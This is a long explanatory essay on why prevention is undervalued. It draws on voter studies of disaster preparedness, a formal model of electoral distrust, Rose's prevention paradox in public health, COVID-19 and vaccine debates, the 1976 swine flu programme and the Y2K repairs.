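Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), a university news article about the study, describes Americans as voting for candidates who put prevention ahead of relief. This description combines two separate findings, one about imaginary candidates and one about real votes on bonds, funds and taxes. A ballot measure states its purpose on the ballot, so voters don't have to notice a levee, remember who paid for it or weigh it against the governor's record on schools. Because this removes most of the opportunities to overlook prevention, referendums are strong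 evidence that voters don't dislike it.

### What do voters know?

Voters may not know the returns on prevention, or what their own officials have done about it. Bechtel and Mannino tested whether learning about the returns makes a difference. Before dividing the $100 million, one randomly chosen third of their respondents read that, according to experts, more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Another third read a short description of disaster relief, and the rest read neither.

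On average, people with no extra information gave $44.4 million to preparedness. The Katrina figures raised this by about $5 million, while the description of relief made no difference. The effect was clear and similar for supporters of different parties, but it was small given the claim that preparedness could have prevented 93% of the damage. People who read that claim still gave about half the money to relief. Some may have doubted the figures, and others may have believed in preparedness already. It is also reasonable to want money ready for victims even when prevention is the better investment.

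Bechtel and Mannino also described a town whose river floods about once in ten years. They asked respondents how they would vote on a local government proposal for a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million, and randomly set the cost at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. The dam would save an average of $2 million a year, so the cheapest version would pay for itself in about a year and the most expensive in about seven. Even at $2 million, more than 30% of respondents were opposed or indifferent. Support fell as the cost rose, as one would expect if respondents paid attention to the terms.

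Some opponents may have had reasons unrelated to the returns. Republicans rated the dam about half a point lower than Democrats did on a ten-point scale. The most committed environmentalists did not favor it more than people with little interest in the environment, possibly because dams damage rivers.

Bechtel and Mannino found no evidence that people who have lived through a disaster value preparedness more, whether they measured experience by people's own reports of being affected or by county records of injuries and damage. Gilens and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between experience and support. Bechtel and Mannino suggest that experience corrects beliefs about the danger but not about the remedy. Flood victims, for example, see the damage but not how much of it a levee would have prevented. Patience was a better predictor of support. The most patient respondents gave preparedness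 about two percentage points more of the budget and rated the dam more than half a point higher. Delay therefore seems to matter a little even when the benefits are spelled out.

There is much less evidence on whether voters know what their officials have spent. Gilens and colleagues argue that people hear more about relief because it follows a newsworthy event, and that voters would reward prevention if journalists covered it. This is plausible, but they did not measure what anyone knew about a real incumbent. They also cite Arceneaux and Stein's study of a large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents had an opinion on whether government policies had left their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and those opinions were correlated with how they felt about the mayor. People can evidently notice preparedness after a flood, but the study does not show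 whether they notice it without one.

### What legislators believe about voters

Politicians may supply too little prevention because they misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and members of the public in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. But legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on the study, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

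Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor gave respondents figures for their state's spending and past disaster damage before asking them about spending. Gilens and colleagues report that the average respondent then wanted preparedness and relief spending each to rise to about six times the current amount. Respondents probably gave little thought to the cost, so the size of the increases is less informative than their similarity.

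Legislators may misjudge what people want but still know what wins elections. A state senator who has seen colleagues gain votes from relief cheques but none from culverts has good reason to focus on relief. She then has little reason to publicize the culverts, so voters don't hear about them and can't reward them, which seems to confirm her judgment. Gilens and colleagues suggest a loop like this, though neither survey traced one through an actual election.

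The size of the public majority may not sway legislators. After a storm, flooded households demand help loudly, while the much larger number of people who would benefit from a levee rarely ask for one. Reader comments on Andrew Gelman's blog post about the research, *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, suggested that organized interests may also matter. Earthquake rules impose costs on construction firms and floodplain rules on developers, and both groups may be better organized than the people the rules protect. In the same post, Mendelberg called it an interesting question whether prevention experts lack influence because politicians underestimate public support.

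### Effort and results in Malawi

Voters who distrust prevention may doubt that the work will succeed or doubt the motives of the person who orders it. Hartmann looked for both kinds of doubt in southern Malawi, where floods are so frequent that people already know the danger. In November 2018, interviewers showed 810 villagers six pairs of imaginary parliamentary candidates and asked which of each pair they would vote for. The candidates differed at random in seven respects, including how much work they had put into a disaster preparedness plan and whether the plan had limited the damage from a recent flood. Because the features vary independently in this design, called a conjoint experiment, researchers can estimate how much each one affects a candidate's chances.

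| What villagers learned about the candidate | Change in the chance of choosing him, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Put a lot of work into a preparedness plan | +5 |
| Attended meetings to coordinate relief | +9 |
| The preparedness plan limited the flood damage | +11 |
| Donated funds to the village | +12 |
| Visited the disaster site and talked to victims | +16 |
| Convicted of embezzling humanitarian aid | −24 |

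Villagers valued a successful plan about as highly as a donation, and the one-point difference could easily be due to chance. They gave clearly less credit for working on a plan than for working on relief. Hartmann concludes that villagers want protection but expect preparedness efforts to fail more often than relief efforts. They rewarded a visit most, although visits don't prevent harm.

The results in the table support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Every description included whether the plan had limited the damage, so villagers did not have to guess whether the candidate's work would succeed. Doubts about success therefore cannot easily explain why effort earned so little support. Effort earned the same support whether or not the plan had worked. Villagers may have been thinking about the next flood, or planning may have impressed them less than attending relief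 meetings did. Hartmann also found that preparedness work earned more support from villagers who had seen more examples of it succeeding. This fits his explanation, but he calls the evidence suggestive, and he had not registered the hypothesis about effectiveness before collecting the data.

The evidence that voters distrust politicians' motives is even weaker. If villagers saw preparedness as a chance to steal, working on a plan should have helped an honest candidate more than one convicted of embezzlement. It helped the embezzler about one point more, a difference well within the margin of error. The test was not very sensitive, since it could have missed a gap of three or four points when the total gain from effort was only five.

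The American surveys are consistent with the Malawian result on this point. Gilens and colleagues asked respondents to rate arguments for favouring relief, including that prevention money is harder to monitor and easier to misspend. Respondents rated this argument at 0.52, about halfway between a "fair" reason and a "good" one, and rated several others higher. Bechtel and Mannino found no relationship between how much people trusted politicians and what share of the budget those people gave to preparedness.

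### Why rational voters might punish prevention

In theory, distrust can still lead politicians to neglect prevention, even when voters want it and make no mistakes. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a formal model in which fully rational voters re-elect politicians who neglect prevention and would punish those who spent more on it. Politicians in the model know more than voters about how much prevention is needed. Some are self-serving and profit from the spending, for example by steering contracts to friends. As Hartmann describes the model, voters can see prevention spending, disasters and relief, but not how likely a disaster was beforehand or which politicians are self-serving.

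A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Of 100 states, 80 have public-spirited governors and 20 have self-serving ones. In each group, 30% of the states need a levee. Voters see only whether the governor builds one.

Suppose at first that governors ignore elections.

1. The public-spirited governors build only where a levee is needed, which is 24 states.
2. The self-serving governors build in all 20 of their states, because the contracts pay whether or not the levee is useful.
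3. Voters now see 44 governors who built, of whom 24, or 55%, are public-spirited. All 56 who did not build are public-spirited.
4. A newcomer drawn from the same pool would have an 80% chance of being public-spirited. Voters do better by replacing everyone who built and keeping everyone who did not.

Governors can work this out too. Suppose the public-spirited ones want so much to stay in office, perhaps because they fear a corrupt successor, that they stop building even where a levee is needed. Five of the self-serving governors also stop building, because they value another term more than the contracts. The other 15 take the money and build.

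| | Public-spirited | Self-serving | Share public-spirited |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Governors ignore elections* | | | |
| Built a levee | 24 | 20 | 55% |
| Did not build | 56 | 0 | 100% |
| *Governors want re-election* | | | |
| Built a levee | 0 | 15 | 0% |
| Did not build | 80 | 5 | 94% |

Voters replace the 15 governors who built levees and re-elect the other 85, because 94% of those 85 are public-spirited, compared with 80% of newcomers. Voters know that about 26 of the 85 states need a levee and lack one, but they don't know which. A governor who built a needed levee would look like one of the 15 and lose office. Nobody can do better by acting differently while everyone else acts the same.

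Even a flood does not change this pattern. It shows that the state needed a levee, but all 85 governors would have held back from building one whether it was needed or not, so voters still cannot tell which of them are self-serving. Voters are less suspicious of relief because anyone can see the flooded houses.

The example reproduces the main results in Gailmard and Patty's abstract. Voters who are neither short-sighted nor hostile to levees are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish anyone who spent more.

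The model shows that distrust could weaken the electoral rewards for prevention, but there is little evidence so far that it does. If distrust were the cause, the model predicts that voters would penalize politicians for spending more on prevention. Healy and Malhotra's estimate was slightly negative but compatible with no effect, and the hypothetical American governor in the survey gained support by spending more. However, the survey gave respondents no reason to suspect the governor, whereas a real opponent would probably give voters one by mentioning the contractors.

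If the model is right, a campaign to tell people that prevention is worth its cost on average won't do much good, because voters already accept that some levees are worthwhile and need to know whether the proposed one is. Hartmann draws the same lesson. An independent assessment published before the governor decides would tell voters this, and would make it safer for an honest governor to build.

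### A leader's own calculation

Politicians may have reason to neglect prevention even when voters trust them completely. Bechtel and Mannino argue that leaders who seek re-election may prefer short-term responses with instant benefits, although this leaves society underprepared. They cite Fox and Van Weelden (2015), who model leaders' incentives to prepare for crises.

Another example, also with invented figures, illustrates the basic incentive. A mayor has enough money for either a levee or a new road and faces an election in four years. The chance of a serious flood is 2% a year.

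- The chance of at least one flood before the election is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%.
- The levee would last 50 years, and the chance of at least one flood in that time is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The town will probably need the levee eventually, but probably not before the mayor's next election. Suppose the road would certainly gain her one percentage point of the vote, while the levee would gain her votes only if a flood came and people saw it hold. If the chance of a flood before the election is 8 percent, the levee is the better choice for her only if it would gain her more than 1 / 0.08, or roughly 13 points, in the event of a flood. Gasper and Reeves's estimates suggest it would gain her far less.

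If voters give the mayor credit when she builds the levee, she no longer needs a flood before the election to benefit from it, and two points of credit would make the levee a better electoral choice than the road. The American survey respondents said they would give such credit. Whether they do so in real elections depends on whether they hear about the levee and remember it when they vote.

### How far do the findings of 2009 and 2026 conflict?

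Prevention wins votes only if people want it, learn that it has happened, connect it with the right politician and care enough for it to affect their vote. Healy and Malhotra measured the combined result of these steps in presidential elections and found no detectable reward. Gilens and colleagues measured whether people want prevention, then gave them the information and linked it to a politician before asking about their vote. The two studies' main measurements are compatible, because a large majority can want prevention while presidents gain nothing by funding it.

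Healy and Malhotra wrote in 2009 that "voters seem interested only in the cure". The surveys and referendums make that very hard to maintain, at least for Americans. The 2009 data did not establish it either, because election returns don't show whether voters oppose a levee or have never heard of it.

Gilens and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they conclude that the problem "does not seem to lie with voters, but with institutions". A politician responds to the votes she expects, so she has little reason to invest in prevention if people who want it don't vote accordingly. If voters overlook prevention because newspapers ignore it, her incentive is the same whether the voters or the newspapers are to blame.

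Dislike is the weakest of the three explanations. The evidence best fits the view that voters overlook prevention, because they tend to support it when a survey or ballot presents it to them but not when they have to notice it themselves. This is an inference from comparing different studies, since none of them varied what voters knew about a real incumbent's prevention spending and then measured how they voted. Distrust is coherent in theory but has little direct support, although Malawian villagers did give more credit for protection that had already worked than for the effort to provide it. Voters can judge most prevention only by the effort, because the disaster it guards against has not yet happened.

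## What is the prevention paradox in public health?

Disaster officials struggle to show what a levee has achieved, but public health officials can often use trials and good records to show how many heart attacks or road deaths a measure prevents. Public health officials still find it hard to win support. In *Strategy of prevention* (1981), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained why by describing what he called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that does a population a great deal of good "offers little to each participating individual".

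By 1985 Rose had built this into a wider argument that doctors tend to confuse why a particular person falls ill with why an illness is common in one population and rare in another. A cause is hardest to detect when everyone is exposed to it. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would find only differences in susceptibility, and would conclude that the disease was genetic. Rose thought diet was such a shared cause of heart disease in East Finland, where the disease was very common. Cholesterol levels there barely overlapped with those in Japan, where heart disease was rare, but comparing Finns with one another revealed little about the reason.

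A health service can look for the people most at risk and treat them, which Rose called the high-risk strategy. Or it can try to lower everyone's risk a little, for example by reducing the salt in bread, which he called the population strategy.

The high-risk strategy suits both doctors and patients. Rose's team screened about 20,000 London civil servants and picked out about 1,500 smokers who also showed other signs of heart or lung risk. The team counselled a random half of them, and many of those counselled stopped smoking. Rose thought this was because they knew they had a special reason to stop. But doctors are poor at predicting who will fall ill. In a British heart disease project, 2% of the men had both risk factors and early signs of disease. Over five years, 22% of these men had a heart attack, but 88% of all the heart attacks happened to other men. In *How many future dementia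 cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues also found that, over 29 years, most dementia cases arose among people at normal risk and most people at high risk never developed dementia.

### One case for every 2,000 people

A large group at low risk can produce most of the cases of a disease. Suppose a million people face a disease, and a measure cuts each person's risk by a quarter.

| | High-risk group | Everyone else |
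|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Risk of the disease | 5% | 0.2% |
| Cases without the measure | 500 | 1,980 |
| Cases the measure prevents | 125 | 495 |
| People taking part for each case prevented | 80 | 2,000 |

The last row is what doctors call the number needed to treat, a figure that *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* connects with Rose's paradox. It is one divided by the reduction in risk:

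1 / (0.05 × 0.25) = 80 and 1 / (0.002 × 0.25) = 2,000.

About four-fifths of cases occur among the 990,000 people at lower risk. Eliminating the disease in the high-risk group would prevent only 500 cases, about as many as the modest measure prevents among everyone else. But the measure lowers each lower-risk person's risk only from 0.2% to 0.15%. Of every 2,000 who take part, 1,996 would have stayed well anyway, three fall ill despite the measure, and one avoids the disease because of it, though nobody can tell who that person is.

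This example involves no uncertainty. Even if the minister published the figure of 495 and every voter believed it, no one would have a personal reason to be grateful. Rose's paradox can therefore arise even when people judge a measure's effect correctly. The preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation makes a danger look small, depends on people misjudging that effect, so better evidence should help much more with it than with Rose's paradox.

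The prevention paradox also differs somewhat from the public good problem, since a seat belt mainly protects its wearer. But the benefit to each wearer is small, because many hundreds of people must wear seat belts to prevent one death, according to Travelwest's *The prevention paradox and population strategies applied to transport*.

A small benefit can't justify much inconvenience or danger. If the measure in the table seriously harmed one participant in 2,000, it would do as much damage in the larger group as it prevented. Rose's example was a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, though its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. He therefore asked for stronger evidence of safety when a measure adds something new to people's lives, such as a drug or a vaccine,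 than when it removes something harmful, such as smoke.

Doctors have weak incentives too. Rose noted that many doctors who began enthusiastically advising patients to stop smoking lost heart when only 5 or 10% did, although that rate would save many lives across a country. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* argues that money and political attention are also drawn towards individuals. A minister can visit a clinic for high-risk patients and meet people it has helped, but she can't meet the people helped by a change in the salt content of bread.

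### When the high-risk strategy is the better choice

Favouring the high-risk group can be a sound decision. Treating a small group can be more efficient if most cases arise in it, as *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out. The choice also depends on how much a population measure can realistically achieve. *Preventing coronary heart disease* (Jackson, Lynch and Harper, 2006) discusses a Canadian comparison that assumed a population strategy would cut coronary deaths by only 2.7%. A cut of that size across the million people in the table would prevent about 67 cases, roughly half the 125 prevented by treating the high-risk group.

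There is also a moral argument for helping the people in most danger first. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* treats the choice as a possible conflict between protecting the vulnerable and doing as much good as possible. Population measures may also widen social inequality. Franzkowiak's *Präventionsparadox*, a glossary entry for Germany's federal public health institute, reports the criticism that better-educated people at low risk usually gain the most from them. But Doyle, Furey and Flowers (2006) argue in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that changes in social norms have benefited the most deprived. So weak support for a population measure doesn't by itself prove that voters or ministers have misjudged it.

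### Drosten's prevention paradox

In 2020 the phrase became popular with a different meaning. Christian Drosten, director of the Institute of Virology at Berlin's Charité hospital, was the German government's main expert on the new coronavirus, and some people sent him death threats. "Now, what I call the 'prevention paradox' has set in," he told the *Guardian* in April (Spinney, 2020, *Christian Drosten*), in a passage that the health news site CodeBlue reprinted. He said Germans could see that their hospitals were not overwhelmed, so they didn't understand why their shops had to shut, and they weren't looking at New York or Spain.

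Business Insider reported the death tolls at the time as 5,976 in Germany and 54,877 in the United States. The United States has about four times as many people, so its toll per head was a little over twice Germany's.

Drosten was describing the preparedness paradox. His critics doubted that the restrictions had prevented many deaths, while Rose's paradox arises even when everyone agrees on how many deaths a measure prevents. Both paradoxes may well have applied to German shopkeepers. A healthy 30-year-old who lost her income had little to gain personally from the closures, and a better estimate of the lives saved would not have changed that.

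A year later, in the newspaper *Welt*, the philosopher Markus Gabriel accepted Rose's version of the paradox as science but called Drosten's pseudoscience (Gabriel 2021, *Das Präventionsparadox-Paradox*). He argued that Drosten's version lets forecasters say they were right if a catastrophe comes and that the measures worked if it doesn't. Because the argument fits every outcome, he wrote, it explains nothing and allows forecasters to excuse any error instead of revising their models.

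He criticized the "federal emergency brake", a law of April 2021 that imposed closures and curfews in districts with high infection rates. Before it passed, he wrote, modellers had presented more than 100,000 infections a day and the collapse of the health system as already unavoidable, but neither happened. Infections then also fell in Italy, Spain and Switzerland, where the German law could have had no effect.

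Gabriel is right that a mild outcome proves nothing by itself, and he has a good point about the wording of forecasts. Ferguson's estimate for Britain assumed no controls, so a lower toll under strict measures could not refute it. But if a modeller says that a rise is unavoidable and it doesn't come, the claim was wrong, and the prevention paradox can't be used to defend it.

Still, he goes too far in calling the idea untestable, since his own comparison with Italy, Spain and Switzerland tests it. The comparison is evidence against the view that Germany needed this particular law to bring infections down. It is much weaker evidence about restrictions in general, because those countries had their own restrictions, and vaccination and warmer weather were helping across Europe.

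### What evidence can separate success from overreaction?

Researchers can often check whether a danger was real without knowing anything about the measures against it. For a virus, they can estimate the infection fatality rate, which is the share of infected people, tested or not, who die. Restrictions mainly affect how many people catch the virus, so the death toll can be low even when the fatality rate is high.

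The Society for Virology's *Five Years of COVID-19* (2025) puts the infection fatality rate early in the pandemic at about 0.5–1%, or 10 to 20 times a typical rate for seasonal flu. The society represents more than 1,300 virologists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It was defending advice from its own field, but its estimates rest on studies from several countries, including large antibody surveys in Spain. The society also explains why it distrusts a much lower German estimate of 0.26–0.28%, which came partly from a local study with seven deaths and a company study with five positive cases.

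To find out whether the measures worked, researchers look for places, times or amounts that differed.

Comparing regions can show roughly what might have happened under another policy. Sweden had lighter restrictions than other Scandinavian countries, and its COVID-19 death rate in the first wave was about ten times theirs. Much of this difference has been attributed to outbreaks among old people, including those in care homes. A single country is weak evidence, since the virus may have arrived in Sweden earlier or more often than in the other countries.

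Timing can help show whether a measure had an effect when it starts or stops on a known date. Most studies found that infections rose after schools reopened. This is stronger evidence that reopening caused the rise if schools in different places reopened in different weeks, because a change in the weather could then explain less of it. Timing can also mislead, because governments tend to impose restrictions when infections are near a peak, and people often start staying at home before they are legally required to. Some of the later fall in infections would therefore have happened without the restrictions.

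Dose means the amount of a measure. If limits on gatherings work, stricter limits should work better, and the reviews the society relied on found larger effects where the permitted groups were smaller. But here too, other measures could explain the difference, since a government that bans groups of five has probably also closed bars.

These methods can also show that a measure had little effect. The same reviews, which Britain's Royal Society commissioned, found that border closures did little to keep the virus out, which counts against defending them with the prevention paradox. The reviews also found that the evidence for general hygiene rules was weak. They found that school closures reduced infections and deaths, but that doesn't settle whether the closures were worth the harm to children. In August 2020 the society argued for avoiding further school closures.

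The German dispute has continued. In *COVID-19 Pandemie*, a statement to the parliament of Hesse, Gottschalk (2026) argues that much of the response departed from the evidence-based strategy experts had developed over many years. This is partly an objection to the measures governments chose, which can't be refuted by pointing to a low death toll.

### Fineberg's list

In *The Paradox of Disease Prevention* (2013), Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, listed twelve obstacles to prevention:

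- Success is invisible.
- Prevention lacks drama.
- Statistical lives have little emotional effect.
- The rewards may take a long time to appear.
- The benefits often go to someone other than the payer.
- Advice may be inconsistent.
- People may have to change their behaviour permanently.
- People fear harm caused by acting more than harm caused by doing nothing.
- Society accepts avoidable harm as normal.
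- Prevention is expected to save money, while treatment need only be worth its cost.
- Commercial interests may conflict with prevention.
- So may personal, religious or cultural beliefs.

Only the first three obstacles are mainly about what people can see or picture. The list doesn't rank the obstacles or measure how much each one matters.

A health service applies a double standard if it counts the value of better health when deciding whether to pay for a treatment, but judges prevention only by whether it saves money. Suppose the measure in the table costs £10 a head. Among the 990,000 people at low risk, preventing one case means giving the measure to 2,000 people, which costs £20,000. If treating a case costs £15,000, an accountant can report a loss of £5,000 for each case prevented, but that figure leaves out the value of not being ill.

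Fear of causing harm matters most for vaccines, because doctors give them to healthy people. Parents worry when they see their child have a bad reaction, but nobody can tell which vaccinated children would otherwise have caught measles.

### Are vaccines victims of their own success?

Many doctors think successful vaccination can weaken demand for vaccines, and Franzkowiak describes how this could happen. Vaccination makes a disease rare, and people forget what it looked like. Side effects then seem worse than the disease, so confidence falls and fewer people have their children vaccinated. Eventually the disease returns, which may revive demand for the vaccine. Franzkowiak notes that this use of "prevention paradox" differs from Rose's, and it is close to the preparedness paradox.

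Vaccines have made some diseases almost invisible. Britain began a national campaign against diphtheria in 1942. Within ten years there were 376 cases and 23 deaths a year, according to OHE's *Childhood Vaccination* (1984), and by 1962 there were 16 cases and two deaths. A parent in the early 1980s had almost no chance of meeting a child with diphtheria.

There is also some evidence that people who see less danger are less likely to get vaccinated. A 2007 meta-analysis by Brewer, Chapman and colleagues combined 34 studies, mostly of adults. It found a correlation of 0.26 between how likely people thought they were to fall ill and whether they had the vaccine, a modest link that accounts for about 7% of the variation in vaccination.

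In 1974, doctors in London published a report linking the whooping cough vaccine to brain damage in children. Uptake in Britain fell from 81% to 31%, as Gangarosa and colleagues recount in *Impact of anti-vaccine movements on pertussis control* (1998), and large epidemics followed. But most parents went on accepting the diphtheria vaccine, even though diphtheria had practically disappeared and whooping cough had not. If forgetting a disease were enough to make parents refuse a vaccine, they should have abandoned the diphtheria vaccine first. The scare made the difference, and it may have done more damage because whooping cough was already much rarer than it had been, though the uptake figures can't show this.

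Measles vaccination in the United States also suggests that people do not quickly neglect prevention once a disease is out of sight. The country declared measles eliminated in 2000, meaning that it no longer spread there continuously. Coverage among children starting school was still about 95% in 2019–20, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but fell to 92.5% by 2024–25. The decline is more serious than it looks because the share of children without full vaccination rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.5%, and these children often live near one another.

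The consequences were soon visible. The CDC counted 285 measles cases in 2024 and more than 2,200 in 2025, the most since the early 1990s, and three people died. In January 2026 an outbreak in South Carolina became larger than the 2025 outbreak in Texas.

The share of Americans who told Gallup it was extremely or very important for parents to vaccinate their children also fell, from 94% in 2001 to 84% in 2019 and 69% in 2024. Almost all of the drop was among Republicans and people who lean Republican. Measles had become just as rare for Democrats, so its rarity can't explain why the parties diverged. Distrust that grew during the pandemic is a more likely explanation, although the polls alone can't prove it.

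The claim that vaccines are "victims of their own success" is therefore about half right. A long absence of disease probably makes confidence in a vaccine easier to shake, but in both countries uptake stayed steady for years after people stopped seeing the disease, and something else triggered the decline.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

Sometimes a feared harm does not occur, for reasons unrelated to prevention. In early 1976, a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists thought it resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress quickly approved $135 million.

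Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections, and several states briefly suspended vaccination. Investigators found no evidence that the vaccine caused the deaths. When millions of old people visit clinics, some will die in the following days by chance. The vaccine was later associated with about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. David Sencer, the CDC director who had recommended it, lost his job within weeks.

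No pandemic came, but not because of the vaccination programme. The virus had stopped spreading at Fort Dix months before anyone received the vaccine, and it never took hold elsewhere. The timing rules out the vaccine as the cause, though timing often can't show whether a lockdown worked. The quiet winter of 1976 is therefore not an example of the preparedness paradox.

That doesn't make the original decision foolish. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pandemic would have killed one in 1,000 unvaccinated people and the vaccine would have prevented 70% of those deaths.

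- If a pandemic came, vaccinating 40 million people would save 40,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.7 = 28,000 lives.
- If its chance was only 1%, the expected saving was 280 lives.
- At one in 100,000, the vaccine would cause about 400 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. If one in 20 was fatal, 20 people would die.

On these figures the programme was worth the risk, yet 99 times out of 100 the public would see 20 deaths and no benefit. People reacted differently to a similar danger in 2021. AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine caused a rare clotting disorder in 1–3 of every 100,000 vaccinated people aged 20–59, according to the Society for Virology, and Germany suspended its use in that age group. But vaccination as a whole continued, because COVID-19 was killing people at the time and other vaccines were available.

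The episode also counts against the view that politicians always neglect prevention. Ford and Congress committed within weeks, in an election year, to a measure whose success would have been invisible. With the deaths of 1918 in mind, no president wanted to be the one who had refused the vaccine. Richard Neustadt and Fineberg reviewed the programme for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) and criticized officials for being too confident on thin evidence.

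Neustadt and Fineberg's main practical criticism was that officials treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. Officials could have ordered the doses in March and decided in the autumn whether to use them. By then another winter had passed in the southern hemisphere with no sign of the virus.

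## Was the Y2K repair work necessary, and why was it later called a waste?

The year 2000 (Y2K) computer repairs are harder to judge than the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that would have misread dates in the new century. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and within days people were arguing over whether the repairs had prevented a disaster or been unnecessary.

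### The two-digit year

Computer storage was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers left out the century and stored 1965 as 65. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017) recalls that in 1992 a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. The computer had stored her birth year, 1888, as 88, and calculated her age as 92 − 88 = 4.

Such errors would multiply once the current year became 00. A credit card valid until 2000 would seem to have expired in 1900, and a program sorting records by date would put January 2000 before records from the 1900s.

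Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K work, describes several related faults. Some programmers had used 99 to mark the last record in a file. Others knew that century years are not normally leap years but forgot that every fourth one is, so their programs had no 29 February 2000. Some personal computers would jump back to 1980 or 1994 when the century changed, and factories used similar machines to control equipment.

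### How the repairs worked

Organizations first had to list everything that might contain a date, and few already had such a list. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. When Thomas addressed 60 computing directors from one large British group, none was confident that they could rebuild their department's main systems without introducing errors.

Programmers then chose between three main repairs. They could expand every year to four digits, which solved the problem permanently but required changing programs, files and connected systems together. They could use windowing, which kept two-digit years and added a rule for reading them, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. Windowing was cheaper, but it only postponed the fault until the end of the window. The third option was to replace the system.

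Engineers tested systems by setting their clocks forward. When they did this at the Millennium Dome in London, so many errors appeared that the messages scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them.

Y2K repairs became much cheaper as the work went on. In 1996 a repair cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and analysts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998. Instead, automated tools brought it down to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded under United Nations auspices. The cost of repairing an accounting program of 300,000 lines would have fallen from at least $300,000 to roughly $10,000.

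### What did it cost?

Estimates usually put the cost of Y2K repairs at about $100 billion for the United States, including some $9 billion in federal spending, and $300 billion to $500 billion for the world. Only the federal figure is reasonably firm. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives the origin of most of the estimates below.

| Spending by | Estimate | Who made it |
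|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| Whole United States | about $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| Whole United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation (IDC), a research firm |
| Whole United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group, a consultancy |
| World | about $200 billion | John Koskinen, head of the US effort |
| World | $320 billion | IDC |
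| World | $500 billion | a *Newsweek* journalist |

The Commerce Department's figure comes from Brown and Campbell (1999), who warned in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* that the total was hard to estimate. Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's Y2K council, reached $200 billion by assuming that the United States accounted for about half of world spending. In an interview that month, *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000), he said the higher figures did not correspond to reality. Thomas repeats the range of $300 billion to $500 billion but adds that it is "not well evidenced".

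It is also unclear which spending should count as Y2K repair. Many companies replaced old systems they would have replaced within two or three years anyway, so part of the money bought better computers slightly early. Nobody has established the $500 billion total, so it is a poor basis for calling the whole effort a waste or a triumph.

### Was the fault real?

Arguments about Y2K often merge three claims: that the fault was real, that it was worth repairing, and that every dollar was well spent. Evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others. For example, a test that stopped a factory proves the fault existed there, but it doesn't show that money spent on a new photocopier was well spent.

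There is very strong evidence that the fault was real. In 1997 the car maker Chrysler set the clocks at one assembly plant to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the payroll time clocks failed. A Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test in 1998, and its computers shut down the reactor. Visa found that 10% of its card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its "intelligent systems" would have stopped, according to Koskinen.

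Thomas took some of his examples from press reports and private conversations, and he had sold Y2K services himself. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Mini Y2K on the way*, saw no reason to believe the anecdotes about failed tests. But some failures happened after the date change, in systems that nobody had repaired properly. The most serious one Thomas describes was in software used to screen pregnant women for Down's syndrome, at laboratories serving nine British hospitals. The program had worked for ten years, but from January 2000 it got the women's ages wrong, and more than 150 women received incorrect results. Some women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

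Most other failures were minor. Some shops' card systems charged customers for the same purchase every day until the bank installed a fix that was already available. Wind-shear detectors failed at six American airports, and technicians got them all working again in just over two hours.

Some of the evidence for the repair work is weaker than it sounds. Koskinen told Winter, in *Separating Hype from Reality*, that the detectors had gone out at "every major airport", and he also mentioned the loss of a US intelligence satellite system. In the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, Peter Neumann attributes the satellite failure to a botched Y2K repair. The failure is therefore evidence that hurried repairs are risky, and a poor argument for doing more of them.

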